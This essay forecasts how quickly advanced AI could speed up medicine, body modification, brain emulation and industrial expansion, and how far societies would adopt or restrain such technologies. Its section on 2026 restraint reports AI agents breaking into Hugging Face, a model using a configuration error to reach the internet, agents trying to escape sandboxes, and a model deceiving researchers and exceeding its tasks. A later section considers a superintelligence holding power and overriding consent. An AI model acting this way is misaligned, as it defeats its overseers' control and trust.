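Another reply quoted Amodei saying in an interview that in biology "at some level, you just have to try things". Later in the interview he said that an AI with no need to care about people could perhaps go to Mars and build its own society of automated factories. He added that there is a maximum rate at which AI can improve human society in a humane way. His forecast is partly about what people should allow, so it doesn't show that he thinks faster change is technically impossible.

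The readers then argued about how much a superintelligence would need experiments. One said that the laws of physics fit on a postcard, so experiments mostly save computation. Others answered that you can't work out what exists from the laws alone, and that a mind that knew only physics would still have to find out what a dog is. They ended up fairly close, with the first reader agreeing that a superintelligence would need new data, but far less than people do.

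A superintelligence could probably skip most of the failed experiments that biologists now run, but it would still have to wait for the results of trials that measure mortality. An Anthropic employee in the earlier discussion put the chance of nanotechnology, Dyson spheres and similar inventions within Amodei's five to ten years at 30–40%. Microscopic machines that repaired cells directly would also need a trial, though their effects might be large enough for a short one to detect.

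### How long does a trial have to last?

Amodei argues that trials are slow mainly because most drugs barely work. Statistics supports him. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual standard of evidence, a trial with two equal groups needs about

deaths = 31.4 / (ln h)²

where h is the death rate in the treated group divided by the rate in the untreated group. If a drug cuts deaths by 20%, h is 0.8 and the trial needs about 630 deaths. If it cuts them by 80%, the trial needs only about a dozen.

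Suppose a trial enrolls 10,000 people whose risk of dying is 2% a year, about that of seventy-year-old Americans, and gives half of them the drug that cuts deaths by 20%. About 100 people die each year in the untreated group and 80 in the treated group, so the trial reaches 630 deaths after three and a half years. A trial of 100,000 people would reach that number in about four months. At $10,000 per participant, the larger trial would cost a billion dollars, which a rich government could easily afford for a drug that might prevent a fifth of deaths.

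This calculation assumes the drug works at full strength from the first day. A drug that slows ageing would lower the death rate only gradually, because both groups are equally old when treatment starts. If it halves the speed of ageing, the treated group's death rate takes about five years to fall 20% below the other group's. Even if it stops ageing, this takes two and a half years. The table shows roughly how long each trial would last if everyone joined on the same day.

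| Participants | Deaths fall by 20% at once | Ageing slows to half speed | Ageing stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3.5 years | 6.5 years | just over 4 years |
| 100,000 | 4 months | 3 years | 2 years |
| 1,000,000 | 2 weeks | 18 months | 11 months |

Enrolling ten times as many participants makes a trial ten times shorter if it measures the immediate effect, but only roughly halves its length if it measures effects on ageing. Extra funding therefore does much less to speed up ageing trials, which matter most for long-range forecasts.

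A treatment that reversed ageing would be easier to test. If it made seventy-year-olds biologically eight years younger, it would halve their death rate, and 10,000 participants would be enough to detect this in about five months.

Suppose that powerful AI arrives in 2030 and takes three years to find a drug that stops ageing. If everything works the first time, a two-year trial with 100,000 people then ends in 2035. In the earlier population example, ageing stopped for everyone in 2040, which would leave five years to make the drug and deliver it to nine billion people. That is possible, but it leaves almost no room for a failed first attempt. Amodei expects drugs to need "a few tries", each taking about a year. If each trial took two years instead, only two or three consecutive tries would fit into the rest of his ten years, although an AI with many candidates could test dozens at once.

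Adding participants to a short trial cannot reveal a harm that takes decades to appear. From the 1940s, doctors gave pregnant women diethylstilbestrol, a synthetic hormone, to prevent miscarriages. In 1971, researchers linked it to a rare cancer in the women's daughters, most of whom were by then in their teens or early twenties.

Generations' *The End of Aging as We Know It* concludes that a therapy lengthening life by 50% would take at least 50 years to prove. This is true if proof means watching people live 50% longer. A trial could show within a few years that far fewer treated people were dying, and regulators might approve the drug on that basis, but they still wouldn't know whether the benefit would last. Amodei concedes the same about his own forecast, in which AI might double the human lifespan within ten years without anyone being able to know it yet.

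### Ways round the wait

Biologists could save most of this time if they had a biomarker of ageing, a measurement that showed within months how much a treatment would lengthen life. Several candidates already estimate people's age fairly accurately from chemical marks on their DNA. But a biomarker can track age without tracking a drug's effect on lifespan, just as hair greys with age but dyeing it doesn't lengthen life.

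People with irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, so in the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs to suppress the irregular beats. The drugs did so, but a large American trial found that patients taking two of them died more than twice as often as those taking a placebo.

A biomarker of ageing would be trustworthy only if it correctly predicted the number of deaths in trials of several different treatments, including some that fail. Someone therefore has to run those long trials first. A superintelligence could start them all at once and reuse stored blood samples from old trials, so it might need only one slow round. It could then test later drugs much faster. Amodei guesses that a reliable biomarker might be the most important thing missing from longevity research, and adds that it has to stay accurate when researchers optimise drugs to improve its readings.

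Organ models would help mainly with safety. These are small pieces of living human tissue, often on a chip with channels that imitate blood vessels. A 2022 study tested 27 drugs on 870 liver chips. The chips identified 87% of the drugs that had injured people's livers and didn't flag any of the safe ones. Animal tests had missed many of the same dangers. But to replace trials in people, chips would have to do this for every major organ, show how the organs affect each other, and imitate old tissue. They also can't show what happens after twenty years, because they live for only a few weeks.

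A simulation could in principle cover decades in an afternoon, but its accuracy would be limited by what hasn't been measured in the body. It would have to predict trial results in advance, for kinds of drugs that weren't in its training data. To show that it wrongly approves fewer than one harmful drug in a hundred, it would have to correctly reject about 300 in a row. For comparison, American regulators approve roughly 50 new drugs a year. Old trials could supply many of the test cases, as long as nobody had used them to build the simulation.

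The New Yorker's *How to Live Forever and Get Rich Doing It* (2025) quotes the founder of a longevity clinic who hopes that robots will soon run a million experiments a day. That many experiments would help a great deal with organ models and simulations, but they would do little to validate a biomarker until the first long trials had finished.

### AI in biology and medicine by 2026

So far, AI has mostly sped up the early steps of drug development. Rentosertib, a drug for a fatal lung-scarring disease, is the best-known case in which AI both picked the biological target and designed the molecule. Its developer, Insilico Medicine, says it went from choosing the target to the first full safety trial in people in under 30 months, faster than usual. In a 71-patient trial published in June 2025, those on the highest dose gained some lung capacity over twelve weeks, while those on a placebo lost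 a little. The result is encouraging, but the trial was small and short, and it was published more than three years after human testing began.

Another drug, the psoriasis pill zasocitinib, has got further. The Japanese company Takeda reported in December 2025 that it had succeeded in two late-stage trials. Its inventors found the molecule using both physical simulation and machine learning, so it is a product of computer-aided design more than of AI alone. Both drugs went through the usual sequence of trials at close to the usual speed.

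Protein design moves faster because a laboratory can test the results in days. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* describes how two of the company's models designed proteins that stick to chosen targets, a common first step towards a drug. More than 20% of the designs worked, but the success rate ranged from 90% on some targets to zero on another. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* notes that Anthropic reported the results itself, though two outside laboratories did the tests. A protein that sticks to its target can still be toxic or break down in the blood.

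The most disputed result is an enzyme system, which Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* announced in September 2026 as the first finding from the company's new biology laboratory. About 950 copies of Claude searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA, and picked 20 to examine more closely.

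In viruses that infect bacteria, one copy of Claude noticed an odd row of repeated DNA segments, each about 200 letters long, next to genes for a reverse transcriptase and an unknown partner protein. The enzyme was already known, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* explains, so the new part was the repeats and the partner protein. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, call the system ART. They argue that ordinary search software would have missed it, because such software sorts genes only by features specified in advance. People gave Claude its initial instructions and did all the laboratory work. Nobody yet knows what ART does, and other scientists hadn't reviewed the paper when Anthropic published it.

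Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, soon questioned even that. He said his team had been sharing its research with Claude and that the new finding matched its work, according to The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). He says his group has studied the system for four years and used Anthropic's models for the last three, Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* reports. The group hasn't published its results. He wants to know whether Claude reached the finding by its own reasoning or partly through his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knows of no earlier publication describing ART, that Claude wasn't trained on what users typed, and that its biologists can't see those conversations.

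No public evidence settles the matter. If Anthropic is right, Claude independently found what a specialist group had found. Either way, the search shows that AI can scan enormous amounts of DNA and notice what is unusual, but not that it can speed up the work that follows. ART is now about where CRISPR was in the late 1980s, when biologists had seen strange repeats and didn't know their purpose. CRISPR then took 25 years to become a tool. If ART turns out to be useful and Amodei's tenfold acceleration is real, ART should take only two or three years once AI is as capable as he describes. AI isn't that capable yet, so a slower result wouldn't refute him.

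Work on reversing ageing has also reached the stage of human trials. In 2006, the biologist Shinya Yamanaka showed that four genes can turn an adult mouse cell back into something like an embryonic one. In partial reprogramming, researchers switch on some of these genes for a limited time, so that the cell regains youthful features but remains a skin or nerve cell. In January 2026, the company Life Biosciences announced that regulators had cleared it to test three of the genes in patients with damaged optic nerves. The eye is a sensible place to start because it is small and fairly isolated. Cells reprogrammed too far can form tumours, and a treatment for ageing would have to avoid this in every organ.

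### New shapes and new senses

Changing an adult's senses may be easier than changing the body's shape. In 2009, researchers gave two adult squirrel monkeys, colour-blind from birth, a human gene for a light-sensitive pigment. Within months the monkeys could tell red from green. Their brains used signals they had never received before, which suggests that adult humans might learn to use new senses too. Pigments that respond to other wavelengths are a plausible next step, although nobody has tried this in people.

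Changing the body's form is harder because adult tissue has stopped growing and has to keep working during any change. Surgeons can already lengthen a leg by cutting the bone and pulling the ends apart, but only by about one millimetre a day. If the gap widens faster, new bone doesn't fill it properly and nerves can be damaged. At one millimetre a day, adding 30 centimetres, far more than any surgeon would attempt, would take ten months. Amodei says AI might discover how to regrow and reshape tissue through better control of stem cells. Adult salamanders can regrow a whole leg. Humans have many of the same genes, but nobody knows whether our cells could regrow a limb the same way.

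Growing a new body might be faster than reshaping an old one. A farm pig grows from a single cell to about 100 kilograms in ten months, so mammalian tissue can reach the mass of an adult human in less than a year. Human bodies take about eighteen years, and nobody knows how to speed that up without causing deformities. The person's brain would also have to be moved into the new body. In 1970, the surgeon Robert White attached one monkey's head to another's body. The animal could see and bite, but it was paralysed because he couldn't reconnect the spinal cord, and it died within days. Even after a perfect transplant, the person's brain would keep ageing.

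### Copying the brain

Brain emulation, the technology behind Hanson's ems, would avoid that problem, because software doesn't age. An emulated person could use a robot body or a simulated one. Amodei thinks emulation is almost certainly possible in principle, but expects technical and social difficulties to delay it beyond his five-to-ten-year window.

The first difficulty is scanning. In 2024, an international team published a complete map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. In 2025, another team published a map of one cubic millimetre of a mouse's brain, which contained about 200,000 cells and 500 million connections. A handful of automated microscopes took about half a year to image that cubic millimetre. A human brain is about 1.2 million times as large, so the same microscopes would need 600,000 years to image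 it and would produce roughly two billion terabytes of data.

An industrial explosion could supply the microscopes needed. Going from scanning one cubic millimetre in six months to scanning a whole human brain in the same time takes about twenty doublings of capacity, or twenty years at one doubling a year. Faster microscopes would shorten this. All current methods at this resolution cut the brain into very thin slices, so the scan destroys the original.

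A map might not be enough either. Biologists have had a nearly complete wiring diagram of a worm with just 302 neurons since 1986, but nobody has yet built a simulation that reproduces everything the worm does. The diagram shows which cells are connected, but not how strongly each connection acts or how hormones change it. Researchers have done better with part of the fly's behaviour. When they activated the sugar-sensing neurons in a simulation based on the fly map, the neurons that extend the fly's mouthparts became active too. But the simulation treated all neurons as nearly identical and couldn't learn, and a person who could no longer learn would hardly be the same person.

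A convincing emulation would have to remember what the original remembered and keep learning as the original would have. Researchers could check this in a mouse by training it in a maze, scanning it, and testing the copy in the same maze. If the copy failed, a superintelligence would have to find out which unmeasured property of the cells mattered and build a scanner that recorded it.

Once emulation worked, however, it would reverse the order of difficulty. An emulated person could change bodies as quickly as engineers could build them, or immediately in a simulated world. If the emulation ran a hundred times faster than a brain, harms to the mind that take twenty years to appear would show up in a little over two months. Safety testing would be much faster than any trial on living bodies, but the test subjects would be copies of a person.

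## Would societies use these technologies once they could?

Even after a treatment passes every trial, a regulator has to approve it, someone has to pay for it and people have to agree to take it. Similarly, a government or company would have to commit industrial output to a Dyson swarm for years. Many forecasts leave out these decisions and assume that a technology will be built once it is possible.

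### Why Narayanan and Kapoor expect decades

Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* makes the best-known case for slow adoption. It separates invention, application and diffusion. In an example from Jotwell, a journal that reviews legal scholarship, developing a new language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is application, and persuading law firms everywhere to use the tool is diffusion. Faster invention doesn't make law firms change their habits any sooner.

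In his World Bank slides, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the easier part of diffusion, early adoption (such as individuals making simple apps with AI), from the harder part, the later adaptation of whole industries. Electricity shows how slow adaptation can be. Edison opened his first power station in 1882, but electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1900 and only about half in 1920. Factory owners gained little from replacing a steam engine with one large motor. The big gains came from giving each machine its own motor and rearranging the factory around the flow of work, which often required a new building.

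Narayanan and Kapoor's *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) also distinguishes deployment, which makes a technology available, from diffusion, which is people taking it up. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but almost a year after ChatGPT gained "thinking" models, less than 1% of users used them on any given day. The share of American doctors who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis rose from 11% in 2023 to 12% in 2024.

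The ChatGPT figure is weaker evidence than it looks. OpenAI later made ChatGPT choose the model automatically, and the guide says this dramatically increased the use of thinking models, so much of the barrier was the inconvenience of choosing from a menu. Other barriers are harder to remove. Air traffic control still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology, although the harm from the delay is obvious. In law, if both sides use AI to write twice as many motions, cases aren't resolved any sooner.

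Narayanan and Kapoor think this holds even if AI learns to improve itself, because many limits on its power "are (and should be) external". The words in brackets are a recommendation, and they call their view a prescription as well as a prediction. Even good advice about keeping limits in place is not evidence that people will keep them. They also concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does learn to improve itself.

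Binder replies that AI workers would spread more like newly arrived skilled workers than like cars or trains. This argument is strong for new factories, because a firm staffed entirely by robots has no employees to retrain and no old routines to replace. But it is weak for hospitals and legislatures, where people would still have to agree to the change.

### The pressure from rivals

If some countries adopt quickly, others may lose too much by waiting. In a July 2026 conversation with Fin Moorhouse for Forethought, and in an essay the following month, Binder argued that competition makes low growth unstable. If one American state bans the robots, investors build in a neighbouring state, which collects the profits. If the United States gives them up and China doesn't, China soon has far more industry. Even if both countries stop, they have to keep every other country from starting.

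Small holdouts matter because growth compounds. Suppose a country starts with 1% of China's industrial output and doubles its own output every year, while China's grows by 3% a year. If the country can get enough land and ore, it overtakes China in seven years. If its output doubles every 26 months instead, it takes about sixteen years.

Partial restraint would also leave a society behind less restrained rivals. Binder estimates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would double every 20 months. After five years it would be eight times its original size, but a rival that doubled every year would be 32 times as large. *AI is Not Normal Technology* raises a similar objection against Narayanan and Kapoor. It accepts that AI's effects may be gradual at first, but argues that Western countries can't safely slow their defences while their adversaries speed up.

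The argument works when there are rivals and growth gives them something visible to fear, such as weapons. It therefore applies much better to factories than to body modification. A country that banned treatments for ageing would lose some citizens to clinics abroad, but its neighbours would gain little military strength from longer lives, particularly if robots did most of the work and fighting.

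Competition can also end with a winner. If a country with a quarter of world output doubled its production every year while the rest of the world grew by 3%, it would outproduce everyone else combined in less than two years. Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss this possibility in Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, along with reasons why authoritarian governments might have an advantage in industrial growth. Once a country had won, it could stop expanding without fear of being overtaken. Ming China was in a similar position in the 1430s, when it ended its ocean voyages and had no rival at sea to take advantage. In Europe, where states competed, Columbus could take his plan to Spain after Portugal refused it.

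Enforceable agreements can also help societies hold back from using a technology. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out CFCs, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer, and restricted trade with countries that didn't join. Cheap substitutes made this easier. After 2012, someone began making one of the banned chemicals again. Scientists detected it in air samples but didn't report the violation until 2018. They traced much of it to eastern China, and emissions fell. In an economy that doubled every year, a violator growing at that rate would be 32 times larger after five years undetected. Inspectors would have to work much faster, although a complex of robot factories is easier to detect than a gas leak.

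### What happened to earlier technologies

History contains examples of both restraint and its failure, and cost, law and preference all played a part.

| Technology | Outcome | What decided |
|---|---|---|
| Human reproductive cloning | No confirmed birth | Preference and safety fears, with law in many countries |
| Supersonic airliners | Concorde retired in 2003 | Mainly cost, though law closed many routes |
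| Nuclear power in Austria, Italy and Germany | Governments closed working plants or never opened them | Preference, which became law |
| Nuclear power in the United States | Few new reactors after the 1980s | Mainly cost |
| Nuclear weapons | Nine states have them | Rivalry defeated attempts at control |
| In vitro fertilisation (IVF) | More than ten million births | Preference changed |

Cloning a person is probably feasible but dangerous. In 2018, researchers in Shanghai announced the birth of two cloned monkeys from 79 implanted embryos. Many countries ban human reproductive cloning, but the United States has no federal law against it, so the law can't fully explain why people don't do it. Most people find the idea repugnant, and cloning offers parents little that safer fertility treatments don't.

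Concorde carried passengers for 27 years, but burned about a tonne of fuel for each one who crossed the Atlantic. The United States banned civilian supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise, which left airlines with few profitable routes. In 2025, President Trump ordered regulators to lift the ban, so a cheaper aircraft could bring supersonic travel back.

Austria finished a nuclear plant and then voted in 1978, by 50.5% to 49.5%, not to switch it on. Italy closed its last reactors in 1990, after a referendum, and Germany closed its last in 2023. In the United States, the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia cost about $35 billion, more than twice the original estimate. Giving up nuclear power did Austria, Italy and Germany only modest harm because they could burn gas or import electricity. France kept its reactors but did not grow more powerful each year as a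 result, so these cases barely test Binder's argument.

Weapons are a better test of whether societies would hold back from using a technology. In 1946, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb three years later. It signed the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspections, and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. In both cases the Soviet Union saw a military advantage, and nobody could force it to hold back.

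IVF shows that reluctance can fade without any such rivalry. Many Americans thought it immoral in the 1960s, but soon after the first healthy baby was born in 1978, a Gallup poll found that about 60% approved. Gene editing of embryos has gone differently so far. In 2015, the organisers of an international summit said it would be irresponsible to use edited embryos for pregnancies at that stage. The Chinese scientist He Jiankui did so anyway, announced the birth of twins in 2018, and was sent to prison for the work. No wave of clinics followed him, and the children had gained no obvious benefit that other parents could envy.

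Societies would respond to a treatment that kept people visibly young more as they did to IVF than as they did to cloning. Other people would see its effects on the first users and want it too, and if one country banned it, customers would go to another.

### Who wants a longer life or an enhanced body?

When the Pew Research Center asked Americans in 2013 about medical treatments that would let people live to at least 120, 38% said they would want them and 56% said they would not. About two-thirds thought most other people would want them. The answers seem to depend on whether people expect to be healthy in the extra years. In a 2015 survey of 1,000 Americans by Donner and colleagues, about four in five wanted to live to 120 or longer if they were guaranteed physical and mental health.

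These percentages make a large difference to population forecasts. In the earlier example, ending ageing in 2040 added about 5.7 billion people by 2100. The increase would be roughly 2.2 billion if 38% of people accepted the treatment, and roughly 4.6 billion if 80% did. Both figures assume that people elsewhere would accept it at the same rates as Americans, which may not be true.

A survey also can't show whether people will later change their minds. A healthy forty-year-old can refuse a life-extending technology for decades and accept it at seventy, when death is closer. If a tenth of those still refusing changed their minds each year, about two-thirds would have done so within ten years. People who died still refusing would no longer be part of the population, so take-up among the living would tend to rise.

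Enhancement is less popular than preventing disease. In a 2016 Pew survey, 48% of Americans said they would want gene editing that gave their baby a much lower risk of serious illness, but only 32% wanted a brain implant that would improve their concentration and thinking. No such implant existed at the time, and respondents may have been reacting mostly to the surgery.

Actual behaviour varies just as much. By late 2025, about one in eight American adults was taking Ozempic or a similar drug for weight loss or diabetes, according to the health research organisation KFF. American regulators had approved the best-known version for weight loss only in 2021. Yet although hearing aids have existed for generations, fewer than a third of Americans over seventy who could benefit from them have ever used them. Hearing aids can be expensive, uncomfortable and a visible sign of age. A pill that made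 people look younger would avoid the discomfort and the visible sign of age, whereas a non-biological body would require far more adjustment than a hearing aid does.

### What space law permits

The main legal document relevant to a Dyson swarm is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which all the major space powers have joined. It lets every state explore and use space, but forbids claims of sovereignty over the Moon, planets and other celestial bodies "by means of use or occupation, or by any other means". It also bans nuclear weapons in orbit and military bases on celestial bodies. These rules cover private companies too, because their governments have to authorise and supervise them.

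A small swarm of solar collectors would probably be legal. It is less clear whether its builders could mine another planet for material, because the Outer Space Treaty doesn't cover ownership of extracted resources. A 2015 US law lets citizens own the resources they obtain in space, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. Their governments argue that taking ore is different from claiming the land, just as a fishing crew owns its catch but not the ocean.

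That comparison fails if someone takes the entire planet. No other country could explore or use Mercury after a company had dismantled it, which would be hard to distinguish from appropriation. The treaty also requires states to consider each other's interests and to consult before an activity that might cause harmful interference. A complete swarm inside the Earth's orbit would cause extremely harmful interference, because it would block our sunlight.

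The 1979 Moon Agreement covers the Moon and other bodies in the solar system, calls their resources the common heritage of mankind, and provides for an international system to govern mining. But fewer than twenty countries belong to it, and the United States, Russia and China are not among them.

Law could slow the building of a Dyson swarm but probably not stop a determined great power. No court can automatically hear a dispute under the Outer Space Treaty, and any state may leave after one year's notice, which is short compared with the 31 years Armstrong and Sandberg allow for taking Mercury apart. A treaty with inspections would be more effective, since the early work would involve decades of visible launches and mining.

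### How long restraint lasted in 2026

AI companies and a large American state held back AI development in 2026. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, attributed the company's slowdown to this break-in and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might cross OpenAI's highest threshold for dangerous hacking skills. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) reported that the company was moving resources to safety, and Axios's *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that it had paused part of its training for two weeks.

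In September, OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models after a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. Training resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, teams of AI agents tried to escape from their restricted environments and found previously unknown flaws, which the company fixed. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the independent evaluators METR and Redwood Research also found weaknesses in OpenAI's systems in a review earlier in the year, but had not verified the repairs.

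OpenAI also cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (2026) reports that in tests the model had tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released GPT-6.2 Astra about seven weeks later, days before its rival Anthropic was due to go public.

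Texas acted for different reasons. Developers, mainly of data centres, had asked to connect an estimated 474 gigawatts of new demand to the grid (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). That is more than five times the grid's record demand. On 3 August, Governor Greg Abbott halted approvals until the grid operator had audited the projects (Cobler, 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). The operator plans to publish its findings on 10 December.

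Abbott extended the halt to environmental permits on 21 September. La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers* reports that regulators resumed work on these permits in November, and that officials had let some construction permits through in the meantime. SpaceX soon received an air pollution permit for a $24 billion project, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. But Abbott lost re-election to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep projects on hold until lawmakers pass stricter rules. She takes office in January, so Texas may soon pause permits again.

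The table shows how large a rival would become during pauses of these lengths if both sides started at the same size and only the rival kept growing. Neither OpenAI nor Texas faced a rival that grew this way.

| Pause | Length | Rival's relative size, doubling yearly | Rival's relative size, doubling every 16 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI training, August | 14 days | 1.03 | 1.8 |
| OpenAI training, September | 11 days | 1.02 | 1.6 |
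| GPT-6.1 cancelled, GPT-6.2 released | about 50 days | 1.10 | 9 |
| Texas grid approvals, if they resume on 10 December | 129 days | 1.3 | about 270 |

OpenAI's example shows that a company can stop voluntarily in a fierce race, at least for a few weeks. But OpenAI and Texas both stopped to repair something or collect information, and neither gave up the technology. That is quite different from refusing to build superintelligence or robot factories at all. A government could pause like this without losing much ground if each doubling took a year, but if each took 16 days, even a four-month audit could decide which country dominated.

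### If superintelligence holds the power

So far, voters, patients, companies and governments have decided whether to use new technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that people will stay in control. They argue in their guide that controlling advanced AI doesn't seem particularly hard, and that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition. If superintelligence exists and holds power, their evidence about hospitals and law firms is of little use for predicting what it would build, because it wouldn't have to persuade customers or retrain workers before building factories on Mercury.

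People could lose much of their influence even under human rulers, because an automated economy would supply the money and weapons that governments now need citizens to provide. Binder compares this with states that fund themselves with oil and can ignore their people. A referendum like Austria's would then stop a project only if the ruler chose to respect the result.

The slow spread of technology still matters before that point. When a superintelligence depends on people for chips, electricity and legal authority, institutions that are slow to adopt AI are also slow to hand over control to it. Competition encourages a faster handover, because a government that fears its rivals has a reason to let AI run its factories and armed forces sooner.

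Once superintelligence is in charge, the main uncertainty is its goals rather than public demand. A single system with no rivals could dismantle the Sun, as Taylor expects, or leave it intact forever. Several competing systems would face the pressure that Binder describes, without elections or planning disputes to slow them. If a superintelligence deferred to people, as Amodei hopes, their laws and preferences would still decide whether these technologies were used.

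Technologies that change the body differ from megastructures because people have to live in the bodies that result. A superintelligence that cared about consent would offer a treatment and accept a refusal, so surveys would still help predict how many people would take it. A superintelligence that didn't care about consent could remake people who had refused, or leave everyone to age because it had no reason to help.

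## How should a forecaster treat the assumptions?

A forecaster who knew how many AIs would exist, and what people would want from them, would still have to estimate how hard each invention is. In a July 2026 essay for Epoch AI, JS Denain and Anson Ho call this the missing half of debates about AI's future. They argue that people have thought a lot about how capable AI might become, but hardly anyone has worked out how hard it would be to develop nanotechnology or a Dyson swarm. A nuclear weapon is much harder to make than an axe, and unless AI can do more or less anything, similar differences will affect when each future technology arrives.

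### Estimating how hard a technology is

Denain and Ho propose a procedure with three steps:

1. Pick a technology and define it concretely. Their example is a probe that lands in another star system, builds copies of itself from local materials and launches them at a large fraction of the speed of light.
2. State the assumptions about AI, such as how many AI workers there are, how fast they think, how much computing power each one needs and what machines they control.
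3. Estimate how long these AIs would take to develop the technology, or what resources they would need.

Suppose that developing a kind of nanotechnology takes thirty rounds of experiments, each of which depends on the results of the one before. If each round takes a human team a year of thought and two months in the laboratory, the project takes 35 years. AIs that think a hundred times faster than the team would finish in a little over five years. AIs that think a thousand times faster would save only about three more months, but the slower AIs would finish in under two years if they chose their experiments well enough to need only ten rounds. These numbers are invented, but in a case like this the forecast depends mainly on the number of rounds, which a chemist can estimate better than an AI researcher.

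Denain and Ho answer the objection that people have already done this work. Economists usually forecast GDP, and we couldn't tell from a hundredfold rise in GDP whether anyone could upload a brain. Real GDP could even fall during what most people would call explosive growth. Comparisons with fast-breeding animals are weak evidence too, because each side can pick an animal that suits its argument. Armstrong and Sandberg's plan for Mercury comes closer, though it doesn't vary its assumptions about AI. The only public example Denain and Ho can think of is Binder's design for a minimal solar power system.

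Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence, just as a beginner at chess can't predict a grandmaster's moves. Denain and Ho reply that a forecaster can model something weaker, such as a billion AIs that are each at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. If those AIs could develop nanotechnology within a few years, a billion much smarter AIs could too. An estimate based on human-level experts therefore gives a lower bound on what superintelligence could achieve.

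The bound assumes that the superintelligence has the same chips and laboratories as the billion human-level AIs, and the same freedom to use them. If each smarter AI needed a thousand times as much computing power as a human-level one, the same chips would run only a million of them. The argument would still hold, because the superintelligence could run the billion human-level AIs instead. But it doesn't work in reverse, because a superintelligence might succeed where a billion human-level AIs would fail. Denain and Ho think it would still be useful to learn that they would fail, because people could then argue about which additional ability would make the difference.

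### The record of exploratory engineering

Some engineers have correctly worked out what a technology could do long before anyone built it. In 1903, the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket can gain:

speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)

A rocket needs a speed of about 11.2 kilometres a second to escape the Earth. Burning liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen produces exhaust at about 4.4 kilometres a second, so the rocket has to start with about 13 tonnes for each tonne that escapes. Gunpowder exhaust moves at only about one kilometre a second, which raises the starting mass to about 73,000 tonnes. Air resistance and the time spent climbing raise both figures somewhat. Tsiolkovsky concluded that liquid fuel would work, and a rocket first reached space 41 years later.

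His calculation ruled out gunpowder but not every solid fuel. Modern solid fuels have exhaust speeds of about 2.7 kilometres a second, and in 1961 an American rocket that used only solid fuel put a satellite into orbit. A calculation can show that something is possible by finding one design that works, but a calculation showing that a design fails applies only to the materials and methods it considers.

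Arthur C. Clarke proposed in 1945 that three satellites above the equator could relay radio and television around almost the whole world. At the right height, each would circle the Earth once a day and so stay above the same spot. Denain and Ho date the first such satellite to about 19 years later. Clarke got the orbit right but expected the satellites to be crewed space stations, and guessed they might be half a century away.

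Other designs have failed. In 1960, the physicist Robert Bussard proposed a starship that would collect hydrogen from space with a magnetic field and use it as fusion fuel. The ship seemed not to need to carry its fuel to the stars. Physicists later found that collecting the gas could slow the ship more than the fusion would push it. According to a 2021 analysis of one version, the magnetic funnel would have to be about as long as the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

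More often, the design remained plausible but the date was wrong.

| Technology | Date suggested | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Communication satellites (Clarke, 1945) | About 1995 | In use by 1964 |
| Controlled fusion power (the physicist Homi Bhabha, 1955) | By 1975 | A laboratory got more energy from fusion than its lasers delivered to the fuel in 2022, but no power plant exists |
| Spaceship driven by nuclear bombs (Project Orion, 1958) | Saturn by 1970 | The project ended in 1965 |
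| Space colony for 10,000 people (the physicist Gerard O'Neill, 1974) | 1988 | Nobody has built one |

The Nanofactory Collaboration's missed 2023 target belongs with the last three. Physics determines whether a design can work, but when someone builds it also depends on budgets, wars, rivals and customers. Orion's engineers flew a small model with ordinary explosives, but the 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in space made the real ship illegal. Clarke erred in the other direction, partly because he couldn't foresee how quickly electronics would shrink or how much rivalry between the superpowers would speed up spaceflight.

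All these cases have a selection problem. If engineers published a thousand proposals and twenty worked, a list of only those twenty would look impressive. Denain and Ho admit that they chose their examples to illustrate their point and that the record might look much worse if it included every failed attempt. The failures above are selected too, since people remember grand projects like Orion better than modest ones. A fair test would start with proposals not chosen for their outcomes, such as every design published in one engineering journal over several decades. Many would still be hard to score, because a design that nobody has funded hasn't been shown to fail.

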